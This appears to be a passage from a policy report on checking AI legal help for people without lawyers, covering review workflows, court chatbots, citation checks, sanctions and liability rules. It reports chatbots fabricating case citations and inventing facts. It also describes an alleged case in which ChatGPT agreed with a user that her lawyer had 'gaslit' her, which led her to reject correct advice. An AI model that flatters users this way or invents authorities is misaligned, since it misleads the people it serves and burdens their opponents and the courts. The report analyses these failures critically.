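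Most of the saving disappears when the answer depends on each tenant's facts. The lawyer can confirm the ten-day rule once for everyone, but not whether the paper a man handed one tenant on Friday was a summons. If checking such facts takes 15 minutes per tenant, the lawyer needs 250 hours, which costs $50 per tenant. California's tick-box answer form is a compromise in which experts choose the questions once and each tenant supplies the facts.

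*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) finds that the New York courts' and bar associations' rules and guidance on AI mostly leave checking to individual users and offices. One guide tells each legal-aid organisation to work out its own error rates. Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, objects that such tests are small, use different methods and start from scratch every time. Shared tests, rerun whenever a model or the law changes, would let organisations use each other's work.

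### Tools whose answers a professional sees first

Stanford Legal Design Lab's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes a process in which an adviser and a supervisor both see an AI answer before the client hears it. The client explains a problem to the adviser, who may be a trainee. The adviser puts a question to Caddy, an AI tool that searches the government's website and the charity's guidance, then drafts a reply with links. The supervisor edits the draft if necessary and approves or rejects it. The adviser then explains the approved answer to the client, who never uses Caddy.

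In a randomized trial, 80% of Caddy's drafts were good enough to pass to advisers unchanged, according to *Caddy*, a British government summary. Advisers who had the tool were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve clients' problems. A checked reply took about four minutes. Replies had previously taken ten minutes, according to the Stanford account.

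The 80% is the share of answers that supervisors approved, which may differ from the share that were correct. Williams warns that a high acceptance rate can mean either a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. To tell which, a second expert could recheck some approved answers without knowing the supervisor's decisions.

Even advisers sometimes wrote vague or incomplete questions, which led to some of the weaker drafts. Supervisors were also a bottleneck, and some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves. The Caddy team hoped to build a bank of fully vetted answers that advisers could use without a supervisor, so that a rule would again need checking only once.

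Progress has been slower than planned. SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) reports that the project had no direct funding and depended on people giving up about two days a week for a year. Citizens Advice planned a national rollout in 2025, but *Building better frontline services*, a later government page, lists just over 40 offices using Caddy and more than 70 on a waiting list. Reaching all 250 is still an ambition. The page also describes human checks "when needed", whereas Citizens Advice's original rule required a supervisor to review every answer. Some answers may now reach advisers without a supervisor's approval, though the adviser still sees them before the client does.

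American legal-aid staff have tried general AI tools with less formal checking. In *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) gave 91 people up to two months' access to paid tools. Participants managed the risk by choosing safer tasks, such as summarising documents, writing first drafts and turning legal language into plain English. 90% said they were more productive, but only a quarter reported a medium to high gain, according to Law360's *Study sees promise for gen AI tools in closing justice gap*. A randomly chosen group who also got office hours and examples from colleagues did significantly better, so a service that buys the tools without this support may benefit less.

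Chien and Kim think that tools designed by legal-aid lawyers could reach far more people than tools that only help the lawyers. They suggest a voluntary "seal of approval" for such chatbots. A tenant could look for the seal without having to judge the answers, but whoever awarded it would have to retest the chatbot whenever the underlying model changed.

### A letter-writing tool that stayed a prototype

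The Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, in California, helps 9,000 to 10,000 clients a year through its hotline and estimates that another 15,000 calls never reach anyone. Some callers are disabled tenants who need a letter asking the landlord for an exception to a rule, such as permission to keep a service dog in a building that bans pets. A lawyer can take two or three hours to write such a letter.

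Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Demand Letter AI* (2025) describes a chatbot that students built for this task. After staff have screened a tenant, the chatbot asks questions for 10 to 15 minutes and drafts the letter. A lawyer receives the draft with a summary or transcript of the interview and must approve the letter before it goes out. The society's lawyers judged the drafts 80% to 90% ready to send. The students estimated that the tool would save 1.5 to 2.5 hours of staff time per client, but nobody had yet used it with real cases, and law students had played some of the clients in the tests.

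The students had first tried to automate the opening telephone interview. Their script had more than 100 questions, testers found it tedious, and the AI struggled to pick the next question. They left the interview to another team and concentrated on the letter. Even then, the chatbot sometimes kept repeating a question or offered to email the landlord, which it could not do.

### A court chatbot that answers the public directly

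The Alaska court system's chatbot, AVA, helps people with probate, the process of passing on a dead person's property. No human sees its answers before the user does. AVA uses only the court's own web pages and links to them in its replies. The court system's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* page warns that AVA may make mistakes and tells users to check its answers against those pages. The court keeps transcripts and may have outsiders audit them later.

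People therefore did most of the checking before release, and it took much longer than expected. According to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026), a project planned for three months took well over a year and three months. One version told people looking for legal help to try the alumni network of Alaska's law school, which doesn't exist. Testers asked the team to remove the chatbot's condolences because they had already heard enough of them from everyone else.

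The team wrote 91 test questions, but running them and having people review the answers took too long. It cut the list to 16, including some that AVA had previously got wrong. Under one set-up, 20 queries to AVA would cost about 11 cents, so the main burden was checking whether the answers were right.

A 16-question test can miss a high error rate. If the questions were a random sample, a chatbot that got 17% of answers wrong would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. With 91 questions, an error rate of about 3% would give the same chance. Alaska's 16 questions were not random. They were chosen to be difficult, which makes them more useful than these figures suggest, but they can't cover many of the ways grieving relatives might describe an estate.

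The court originally wanted AVA to do what its self-help centre staff do. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, told NBC News that they had scaled back this goal because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete. The court released AVA in January 2026, according to the *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026). It offers general information only, and doesn't review a will or a form the user has filled in.

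### Too many drafts, tired reviewers and trusted machines

Many of the organisations best placed to check AI answers are already short of staff. AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice* (2026) reports that 51% of the advice organisations that responded to a member survey had turned clients away in the past year because they lacked capacity. AdviceUK adds that smaller organisations often can't afford the training and safeguards they need to use AI well.

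A chatbot can easily produce more drafts than such an organisation can read. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds reviewers' capacity. Suppose a supervisor has five hours to review 100 drafts, ten of which are wrong. With three minutes for each, the supervisor catches eight of the ten. If the number of drafts doubles, each gets 90 seconds, and the supervisor might catch only eight of the 20 wrong ones. Twelve wrong answers would then get through instead of two.

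Reviewers may also get worse at catching errors over time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated requests for approval can wear people down until they approve by reflex, and that they may eventually lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Better AI could make this worse. A Caddy supervisor who rejects or edits one draft in five has a reason to stay alert, but one who sees a bad draft only once in 50 may stop looking for errors. A service could test for this by occasionally inserting a draft with a known error and seeing whether the supervisor stops it.

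Reviewers may also defer to an AI tool even when they have time. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues at Stanford (2026) measured this for a tool that helps court staff review requests for default judgments in debt cases. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each review 12 real cases from Los Angeles. The students had to decide whether the company's papers met each legal requirement. For half the reviews, they used the AI tool, which recommended a decision and quoted the passages it relied on.

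Students with the tool judged the average requirement correctly about 94% of the time, compared with 88% for those without it, and took 26% less time. They caught most of the tool's mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that students without it judged correctly. Deferring to the tool's mistakes reduced their accuracy by less than its good recommendations raised it.

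The tool suits this work because a reviewer can check a quoted date faster than they can find it in 55 pages of scanned documents. It helped much less where the answer required more reasoning. To prove it owns a debt, a company has to show every sale of the debt since the original lender gave up on collecting it. Students found only three of the six cases with a gap in that record, with or without the tool.

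Even an alert reviewer can miss an omission, such as the broken heater. Williams points out that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. Reading the transcript of the chatbot's interview might not help if the chatbot never asked about the heater.

Making reviewers think for themselves can reduce their deference to AI. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes research by Buçinca and colleagues in which interfaces that forced people to think before accepting AI advice reduced overreliance, but people rated them lower than easier ones. Users may also resent waiting for a check. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the British government's assistant takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer, and that satisfaction rose when the team simulated faster answers. It would be hard to persuade people used to that speed to accept Caddy's four minutes.

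Even when a reviewer catches a mistake, the client may prefer the AI's answer. In AdviceUK's national poll, 47% of adults said they would follow a free advice service if an AI tool contradicted it, and 12% said they would follow the tool. But the question was hypothetical, and Citizens Advice reports in its *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* that its advisers already have difficulty with clients who don't believe them.

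### Choosing which answers to review

A service that can't review every answer should first review the ones with the highest expected loss from errors. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers a day and its reviewers have time for 100. The numbers are invented, and the bottom row uses the tenant's figures from the earlier examples.

| Type of answer | Answers per day | Chance it is wrong | Chance the user misses the error | Loss if missed | Expected loss per answer | Total expected loss |
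|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court address or opening hours | 600 | 2% | 50% | 1 | 0.01 | 6 |
| Letter to a landlord | 300 | 10% | 80% | 2 | 0.16 | 48 |
| Eviction answer ready to file | 100 | 20% | 90% | 10 | 1.8 | 180 |

The total expected loss is 234 a day. If the reviewers pick 100 answers at random and catch 80% of the errors in them, they prevent a loss of about 19. If they review all the eviction answers instead, they prevent 144, more than seven times as much for the same number of reviews.

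An eviction answer takes longer to review than an address, so reviewers should rank answers by the loss they can prevent per minute of review. If an eviction answer takes 15 minutes, a letter five and an address one, the order stays the same, but the gap between the eviction answer and the letter narrows from about 11 times to less than four.

Choosing answers to review by expected loss also gives a misleading picture of the service's errors. Reviewers who see only eviction answers will find that 20% are wrong, although the error rate for all 1,000 answers is 6.2%. More seriously, they will never see an eviction question that the service has put in the wrong category. The message from the tenant who wrote that a man "gave me another one on friday" might end up among the letters, for example. If ten of the 100 reviews went to a random sample of the other answers, reviewers could find such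 cases, and the loss they prevent would fall only from 144 to about 130.

Checking is easier if the AI can indicate which of its answers are doubtful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. A likely reason is that the second was better at signalling its own mistakes.

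When answers are reviewed matters as much as which ones are reviewed. Auditing past transcripts can improve later answers, but it won't help a tenant who has already missed a deadline unless the service can contact them. AVA tells users not to give their names, which protects their privacy but would make it hard for the court to warn someone who had received a wrong answer. Reviewing a draft before it is used can also do harm if the tenant's deadline passes while the draft awaits review, so reviewers may have to check the most urgent filings before those with a larger expected loss.

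### Testing with the people who will use the tool

Lawyers tend to write good test questions, but users' own questions can be vague. In late 2023, students working with the Stanford Legal Design Lab (2024) watched 43 people use ChatGPT, Bard or Bing Chat to deal with an imaginary eviction notice. One person with little experience of AI typed only "renters rights", while someone with more experience asked, "What are my rights in the state of Florida for eviction?" People typed only 1.6 prompts on average, so a chatbot that needed several exchanges to learn which state the user lived in might not have got them.

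The interviews also show how recruitment can miss the people who need the most help. The students found about half the participants through an online survey company and the rest in the lobby of a California family courthouse, where participants were more likely to be beginners with AI. The chatbots they tested in 2023 are long out of date, but a developer who tests a new one only on online volunteers would still reach too few beginners. Average trust in the chatbots rose from 2.3 to 3.4 out of 6 after people used them, and some participants who said they distrusted the tool still seemed to accept its facts without question, such as the number of days an ordinance required.

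Reporting results separately for each group requires more participants than reporting an average. Suppose a developer recruits 400 people, 40 of whom have never used AI. If half of all participants take the right step in their case, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points for the whole sample and 15 for the 40 beginners. Recruiting 400 beginners would reduce the margin for that group to about 5 points.

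The group with the lowest score may have scored low partly by chance. If a chatbot works equally well for five groups of 40 people, with a true success rate of 80% in each, the lowest of the five scores will average about 73%. A developer should therefore retest the group that seems worst served, using new people, before concluding that the chatbot fails them. The developer should also retest a group that seems to have caught up, since chance could explain that result too.

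Worledge and colleagues checked their court tool for one kind of unfairness by replacing defendants' names with names common among different racial groups and among men or women. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. This is reassuring about names, but all the court papers in the test came from companies that sue over debts, so the test can't show how a chatbot would treat tenants who describe their own problems in different ways.

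A test can also end too early, since a tenant may learn the right deadline from a chatbot and still not file. The Centre for Homelessness Impact is running a randomized trial of a British chatbot that gives housing advice and drafts letters to landlords and councils. The trial will measure whether the chatbot reduces the number of people to whom councils owe a legal duty because of homelessness. That is much closer to what matters than a satisfaction score. But the measure could mislead, because good advice would raise the count if it led people to ask the council for help they wouldn't otherwise have known about.

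### Citation checks when a document reaches the court

A court could check every citation as a document arrives, so that a layperson learns of a fabricated case before the judge or the other side does. No court appears to have published results from such a system. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *New Tech-Powered Ways to Get People Legal Help* describes a similar idea, in which software would check a landlord's eviction papers before the case begins. If the notice gave the tenant the wrong number of days, the clerk would tell the landlord to file a corrected one.

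To check citations, the software would look up each case and send the filer a list of those it couldn't find. It would need a nearly complete database. Suppose a court receives 1,000 documents with ten citations each, and 1% of the citations are fabricated. If the database lacks 10% of genuine cases, as CourtListener did in the test by Liu and colleagues, the software will flag 100 fabricated citations and 990 genuine ones, so only 9% of its warnings will be right. If the database lacks only 0.5% of genuine cases, about two-thirds of the warnings will be right.

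When a check flags a citation, the court should ask the filer about it. A useful notice might read, "We could not find this case. By 20 March, correct the reference, attach a copy of the decision or cross it out." The document would keep its original filing date, so a tenant who had met the deadline wouldn't lose by default judgment while fixing a citation. The judge would deal only with citations the filer had left unresolved.

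Free access to case law would make the notice more useful. If a cited case exists, the court could send both sides a link to it, which would help an opponent who also has no lawyer. Neither the lookup nor the link would show whether the case supports the argument, and a tenant who crosses out a fake case may have nothing to replace it with. Some people might also check less if they knew the court would do it for them, though for many unrepresented litigants that would be a small loss.

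### Checks for people who never reply

A court can't easily tell a tenant that they've left out a good defence, because that would look like taking sides. But it can check whether the party suing has met the legal requirements, which the judge is supposed to do anyway. This check protects people who never open a chatbot or answer the summons. Worledge and colleagues report that only 6% of defendants in Los Angeles debt cases respond.

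The court there receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, and its lawyers have about four minutes for each. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. In 4% of them, a major defect, such as the company having sued too late, should have prevented the judgment. In another 10%, the company should have received less money, and 32% contained errors that the company should have corrected before the court granted the judgment.

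The law students' results suggest that AI is only part of the remedy. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests in one random sample, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. Students working without AI caught eight of the 11 such defects they were shown, and students with the tool caught nine. Both groups had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. The tool helped more when companies asked for more money than they had originally claimed. Students without it caught 11 of 18 such cases, and students with it caught 17. For the most serious defects, a checklist and six more minutes might help the court about as much as the software.

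## Who is made to bear the cost of an error

Some wrong answers will get past every check and harm someone. A tenant who misses a deadline because of one can lose their home, and a landlord's lawyer may spend hours answering a brief full of invented cases. Courts mostly hold the person who filed a document responsible for its errors, even when a chatbot wrote it.

### Who could prevent the error most cheaply

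Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to place each loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, which gives them a reason to prevent it. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff added that this party must also be well placed to compare the risk with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison. Someone who doesn't know that chatbots invent cases can't make that comparison, so they won't look the cases up even if it would take little time.

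Suppose a million people each use a chatbot to draft a document with ten citations. If users looked up every case at two minutes each, it would take them about 333,000 hours in total. If an automatic lookup cost one cent, the chatbot's maker could check all ten million citations for $100,000. The maker's database would lack some genuine cases, so users would still have to look up a few themselves.

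| Error | What the user could do | What the chatbot's maker could do | What the court could do | Probably cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | Look up each case | Look up each case automatically | Check citations on arrival | The maker |
| Wrong deadline | Read the summons | Ask which paper arrived, and when | Require the due date on the papers the tenant receives | The court |
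| Hopeless claim | Pay a lawyer for an opinion | Ask about the facts that could sink it | Dismiss it early | Depends on who knows the decisive fact |

Sadnan Khan sued the supermarket chain ALDI although he had not worked there for the required six months. He knew his dates of employment but may not have known at first that they mattered. A chatbot could have settled the matter by asking him one question. After he received a warning about the claim's prospects, he could have avoided further loss by dropping it.

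### The duty to check what one files

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to anyone who signs a court filing, including people without a lawyer. By signing, they certify, among other things, that they have made an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances" and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their legal claims.

State courts have taken a similar approach. In March 2026, a California appeals court held in *Sheerer v. Panas* that its earlier rulings against AI-fabricated citations apply equally to people without lawyers, according to Cal Attorneys Fees' *First District Court Of Appeal Publishes Opinion Informing In Pro Per Litigants*.

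In one English family case, a mother without a lawyer cited authorities that didn't exist, and said she had used AI to help prepare the document. The Court of Appeal accepted that she had not meant to mislead anyone, the Law Gazette reported. Lord Justice Baker called it "entirely understandable" that people in her position turn to AI, but said that everyone before the court owes it a duty, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *London court absolves mother after AI use*.

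Some courts have considered asking filers for an explicit promise about AI use. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed that lawyers and unrepresented litigants certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its text for accuracy. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad as You Think* recounts that the court decided against the rule. Announcing the decision in 2024, the court noted that its existing rules already required accurate filings and warned that using AI would be no excuse.

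A certificate could still help laypeople learn, before they file, that chatbots invent cases. But a tenant might sign it in good faith after reading the draft twice, without realising that checking a brief means looking up the decisions it cites. The tenant would then have made a false statement to the court as well as citing a fake case.

The question is still open elsewhere. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that the State Bar of California has proposed a rule requiring lawyers to verify the authorities they cite. A proposal in Texas would require everyone who signs a filing to state that its citations, quotations and accounts of decisions are not fabricated.

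Judges have a practical reason to start with the filer, who is in front of them and has signed the document. The company that made the chatbot is usually not a party to the case. This makes the filer the easiest person to hold responsible, but not necessarily the one who could have prevented the error with the least effort.

A duty to verify also does little to reduce the volume of text. A skeleton argument is normally a short outline of a party's case, but in *Hancox v Kenneth Sutherland and Others*, a claimant brought Britain's Employment Appeal Tribunal a 300-page one that he had created with ChatGPT. Employment Cases Update's *practice and procedure* (2026) lists the case among its October decisions. Someone would have to read such a document even if every citation in it were right.

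Lord Justice Birss, the incoming head of civil justice in England and Wales, has suggested a strict page limit on how litigants in person set out their case (Rose (2026), in *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*). That would spare judges and opponents some reading without penalising anyone for an honest mistake. It might also produce clearer claims. According to *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal*, by the British law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, unrepresented workers used to submit short, often emotional descriptions of what had happened, but now submit dense legal documents.

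### What courts charge for a fabricated citation

Most recorded fabrications by unrepresented litigants have not led to a fine. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, found that American courts had ordered at least 24 of these litigants to pay money by March 2026. At about the same time, eDiscovery Today counted 412 American cases in which an unrepresented party alone was responsible, so about 6% had led to a financial penalty. Courts had imposed more than half of the 24 penalties in the previous few months.

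New York state court judges dealt with false material in at least 13 cases over a year, six of which involved litigants without lawyers. The judges did not impose big fines on those litigants, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026).

Courts often warn people first. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, reports that a litigant named Kimmel was warned to verify his citations, then filed papers with dozens more fake or misrepresented cases and blamed editing errors. The court fined him $2,900. In another case reported on the blog (2025), a judge had warned that each bad AI citation might cost $200. The court then fined Michael Jarrus and his mother $300 each for three misrepresented citations. It said it would set fines high enough to deter them unless they proved that they could not possibly pay, and that it might dismiss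 their case if they didn't pay.

Oscar Brownfield, a substitute teacher suing an Oklahoma school district, had to pay a $500 fine, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026). He argued that courts should be more lenient with people who have no legal training, but failed to get the fine removed. He had already spent $1,800 on a course about AI's false statements and ethical use.

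The table compares these penalties with four larger or better-known ones. Law360's *AI-Generated Fake Case Law Leads To Sanctions In Wage Suit* describes the Missouri appeal, and Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions* gives the amounts for lawyers.

| Who filed | Conduct | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Jarrus and his mother, unrepresented | Three misrepresented citations | $300 each |
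| Brownfield, unrepresented | Fictitious cases in a motion | $500 |
| Kimmel, unrepresented | Dozens of bad citations after a warning | $2,900 |
| Karlen, unrepresented | A frivolous appeal with fictitious cases | $10,000 and dismissal of the appeal |
| A plaintiff suing internet registries, unrepresented | Repeated fake citations and duplicate motions | Over $66,000 |
| Lawyers and their firm in *Mata v. Avianca* | Fictitious cases in a brief | $5,000 |
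| Two lawyers in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | Fabricated authorities and other violations | $110,204 and dismissal of the claims |

Reporters chose these cases as worth describing, so they don't show the typical penalty for either group. The largest penalties are also for more than a bad citation. Charlotin told Strom that fabrication is often only one of many reasons for a penalty and that many of the litigants were "vexatious", meaning they repeatedly brought groundless proceedings.

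Courts have more ways to punish lawyers, including removing them from a case or referring them for professional discipline. *After the Hallucination*, a review of 100 cases by legalytics, argues that what lawyers do after discovering an error, such as correcting or denying it, may determine how severe the penalty is.

Clients can suffer for a lawyer's errors too. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* notes that the court in *Couvrette* permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. Such a client can sue the lawyer for negligence and may collect from the lawyer's insurer, but a tenant whose chatbot invented the cases has no comparable route to compensation.

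English courts can also make a losing party pay the winner's legal costs. Penningtons Manches Cooper describes an employment claimant who had cited invented cases and argued that the errors were honest, citing another invented case about making allowances for litigants in person who have family emergencies. The tribunal ordered him to pay several thousand pounds. Robert Buckland, a former lord chancellor, wants judges to use costs orders to discourage low-quality AI litigation (So (2026), in *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation*).

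Costs rules can also help AI users. In November 2026 a High Court judge let successful litigants in person recover the £1,488 they had spent on an AI legal research tool, according to *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool* (Rose, 2026). The losing side therefore paid for a tool that may have been more reliable than a free chatbot. Someone with little money would still have to pay the £1,488 upfront and would lose it if the case failed.

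### Who pays when the court is lenient

When the penalty for an error is small, the other side can be left with much of the cost. The school district in Brownfield's case sought $7,000 for the time its lawyers said they had spent on his motion. Even if the $500 went to the district, it was left with $6,500 of that bill. In the internet registries case, the defence asked for more than $210,000 and got about a third.

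The burden appears to be real, though defence lawyers have an interest in emphasising these costs and judges may have considered some of the hours unnecessary. Kristin White, who defends employers, told Strom that these cases cost 10% to 15% more than a typical employment claim, partly because the plaintiffs file more motions.

A school district can absorb $6,500 more easily than a substitute teacher can, so leniency may put the loss where it does the least harm. That argument fails when the opponent is also poor. In a custody case where neither parent has a lawyer, one parent's invented citations could cause the other several evenings of worry and the loss of a day's wages to attend an extra hearing.

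### Asking people to verify what they cannot

The objection to a duty to verify is that many people can't carry it out. Liu and colleagues call penalties "reactive and unevenly applied" and argue that they don't address the underlying causes. A fine can deter only people who know about the danger before they file.

Official guidance can call for checks that people without lawyers may be unable to make. ICAS's *Guidance from the Upper Tribunal on using AI* summarises a British tribunal judge's advice that AI is a poor way to find new information that the user can't verify independently, and that unrepresented litigants shouldn't rely on its accuracy without checking. This is sensible advice for a lawyer, who can use a chatbot as a reminder of familiar law, but nearly all law is new to a tenant, and much of it is hard to verify.

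The strength of this objection depends on the error. A tenant who has received a warning can usually look up whether a case exists, but may not be able to judge what it decided or notice a missing defence. Rule 11's reference to "circumstances" allows federal judges to expect everyone to look up citations but only lawyers to analyse the law. Most recorded penalties concern citations that a lookup could have exposed, so the checks people are punished for skipping are closer to what laypeople can do than the general duty suggests.

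Many tenants would lose more from being given the wrong deadline than from a fine. Under section 473(b) of California's Code of Civil Procedure, a tenant whose lawyer missed the deadline can usually have a default judgment set aside if the tenant applies within six months and the lawyer swears that the mistake was the lawyer's own. The judge must grant the request unless something else actually caused the default. A tenant without a lawyer who relied on a wrong date from a chatbot has to persuade the judge that doing so was excusable, and the judge may refuse.

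### Two views of the ban on unlicensed practice

American states let people represent themselves but forbid them to practise law for others without a licence. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, Kalish (2026) traces two motives for these bans. In an 1841 case, the Illinois Supreme Court said that the state's licensing law protected litigants from the "ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". By the late nineteenth century, lawyers also faced competition from corporations that did legal work, and in 1917 Illinois prohibited corporations from providing legal services.

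David Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told Law360 (2026), in *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use*, that licensing is supposed to protect consumers from bad legal services but can also become "a mechanism for propping up the earnings of that profession". He thinks policymakers should consider people whose only alternative to an imperfect tool is no help.

The two readings lead to different rules for chatbots. If the purpose is to protect consumers, a regulator should ask whether people do better with the chatbot than they would without it. The regulator might then allow a tool that is worse than a lawyer but much better than ignoring a summons. If the purpose is to reserve legal work for lawyers, a chatbot's accuracy is no reason to allow it, and a better chatbot is a bigger threat to that purpose.

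The effect of a New York bill would depend heavily on its wording. Strom describes it as a ban on AI tools giving legal advice, while *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* describes it as a ban on chatbots posing as licensed professionals. Both say it would let people sue the companies responsible. A tenant with no other help would lose almost nothing if a chatbot had to stop calling itself a lawyer, but a chatbot barred from applying the law to the tenant's facts could no longer tell them when the answer to the summons was due.

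### The insurer that sued OpenAI

The first major test of these laws against a general chatbot came from a user's opponent. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago in March 2026. In its complaint, Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of interfering with a contract, helping a litigant to abuse the courts, and practising law without a licence.

Graciela Dela Torre, the litigant, settled a disability claim in January 2024 and signed away her right to pursue it. According to Kalish's account of Nippon Life's allegations, her lawyer told her a year later that she could not reopen the case. She uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer had "gaslit" her, and ChatGPT answered that he had. She then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to file a motion to reopen the case.

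The insurer Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT helped a woman file 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in one lawsuit, and then start another, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. Nippon Life is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit in May 2026, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and doesn't practise law (The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026)). It also argues that a system that generates text from patterns can't have the knowledge or intent that the other claims require. Nippon Life replies that OpenAI, not ChatGPT, is the defendant and is responsible for how it trained its product. The case was still pending in October.

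Kalish thinks an unlicensed friend who had given Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law. He also finds it odd that Nippon Life relied on the older Illinois statute, written for individuals, rather than the 1917 one about corporations. A ruling for OpenAI might leave open whether the company violated the 1917 law.

Dela Torre's case is hard for any theory of who should pay. A lawyer had given her the right answer, so she could have avoided the loss at no cost by believing him. But if the allegations are true, ChatGPT had received the lawyer's explanation and encouraged her to reject it. OpenAI might have prevented that at little cost by training the model to explain what a signed release means before agreeing with an angry client.

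Any damages in this case would go to the insurer, not to a user whom ChatGPT had misled, and that may be typical of such suits. An insurer with $300,000 in legal bills can afford to sue OpenAI, but a tenant who couldn't find a lawyer for an eviction will struggle to find one to sue a technology company. The threat of liability could then make companies more careful about harming their users' opponents than about harming the users themselves.

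### False promises and defective products

A regulator can act where individual users can't. DoNotPay had advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The commission's order, made final in 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. The company may no longer advertise that its service performs like a lawyer unless it has evidence.

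The order gives companies a reason to test such claims before making them. But it concerns what DoNotPay promised, not whether a particular answer was wrong, so a company that tells users its chatbot isn't a lawyer could give the same bad answers without making the false claim.

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, often without proof of carelessness, but it seldom covers the loss of a legal case. American courts generally don't allow these claims for purely financial losses. They have also been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters relied on an encyclopedia, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product under product liability law. A tenant who relied on a wrong deadline from an AI tool would face both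 obstacles.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement in national law by 9 December 2026, removes part of the obstacle by expressly treating software, including AI systems, as a product. But it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. According to its preamble, purely economic loss should not by itself lead to liability.

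So if a tenant in Lyon loses a €3,000 deposit because a chatbot gave the wrong deadline, the directive provides no claim for the money, though national contract or negligence law might. A tenant who developed diagnosed depression after an eviction might have a claim under the directive, but would have to prove that a defect in the chatbot caused the illness. Anyone suing over a lost case would normally also have to show that they would have won it with the right answer.

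### How each rule would affect someone with no other help

Making companies pay for every loss would give them a strong reason to reduce errors, but it could also make them stop answering. In the earlier example, the tenant who would otherwise ignore the court papers gains an average of 4.62 per answer, after subtracting an expected loss of 0.18 from errors. Suppose the company earns 0.1 per answer. If it had to cover the 0.18, it would lose 0.08 each time and might refuse such questions. Refusing would save the company 0.08 per question, but the tenant would lose more than 50 times as much.

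The company could raise its price instead. The tenant would still gain at a much higher price, but someone three months behind on rent might not have the money. Strict liability therefore works best for users who can pay for their own protection.

A safe harbour would shield a company from liability if its tool had passed an independent test. Suppose testing and repairs add 0.02 to the cost of each answer and cut the error rate from 20% to 10%. The company still earns 0.08, and the same tenant's gain rises to 5.31. The ordinary tenant's gain rises from 0.6 to 1.8, but errors would still cost them an average of 0.9 per answer, and nobody would compensate them.

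A poorly designed safe harbour could protect companies without helping users. In 1999 a federal judge barred Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for preparing legal documents, from sale in Texas as unlicensed practice of law. The state legislature responded by exempting such software if it clearly stated that it was no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The exemption kept the software available, but a disclaimer does little for someone who can't tell which parts of a document are wrong. A useful test of AI legal help would include vague messages from laypeople and count omitted defences as well as fake cases.

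Supervised exemptions are a middle course. In 2020 Utah's Supreme Court began letting approved providers offer legal services outside the usual licensing rules, as long as they reported complaints and harm to customers. A regulator can withdraw approval when the reports show problems, but many users who lose a case will never know the advice was wrong, so complaints will undercount errors. The regulator would also need experts to check a sample of answers.

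| Rule | Who bears the loss from an undetected error | Likely effect on someone with no other help |
|---|---|---|
| Filer's duty, with fines | The filer and the opponent | Help stays available, but a mistake can bring a fine or dismissal |
| Company liable for every loss | The company, if the user can sue | More careful answers, but more refusals or higher prices |
| Ban on unlicensed advice, applied to chatbots | Mostly nobody, because the chatbot stops answering | Loses both the right answers and the wrong ones |
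| Supervised exemption | Depends on the terms of approval | Keeps the help, if small providers can afford the reporting |
| Safe harbour for tested tools | The user, once the tool has passed | Better answers, but no compensation |

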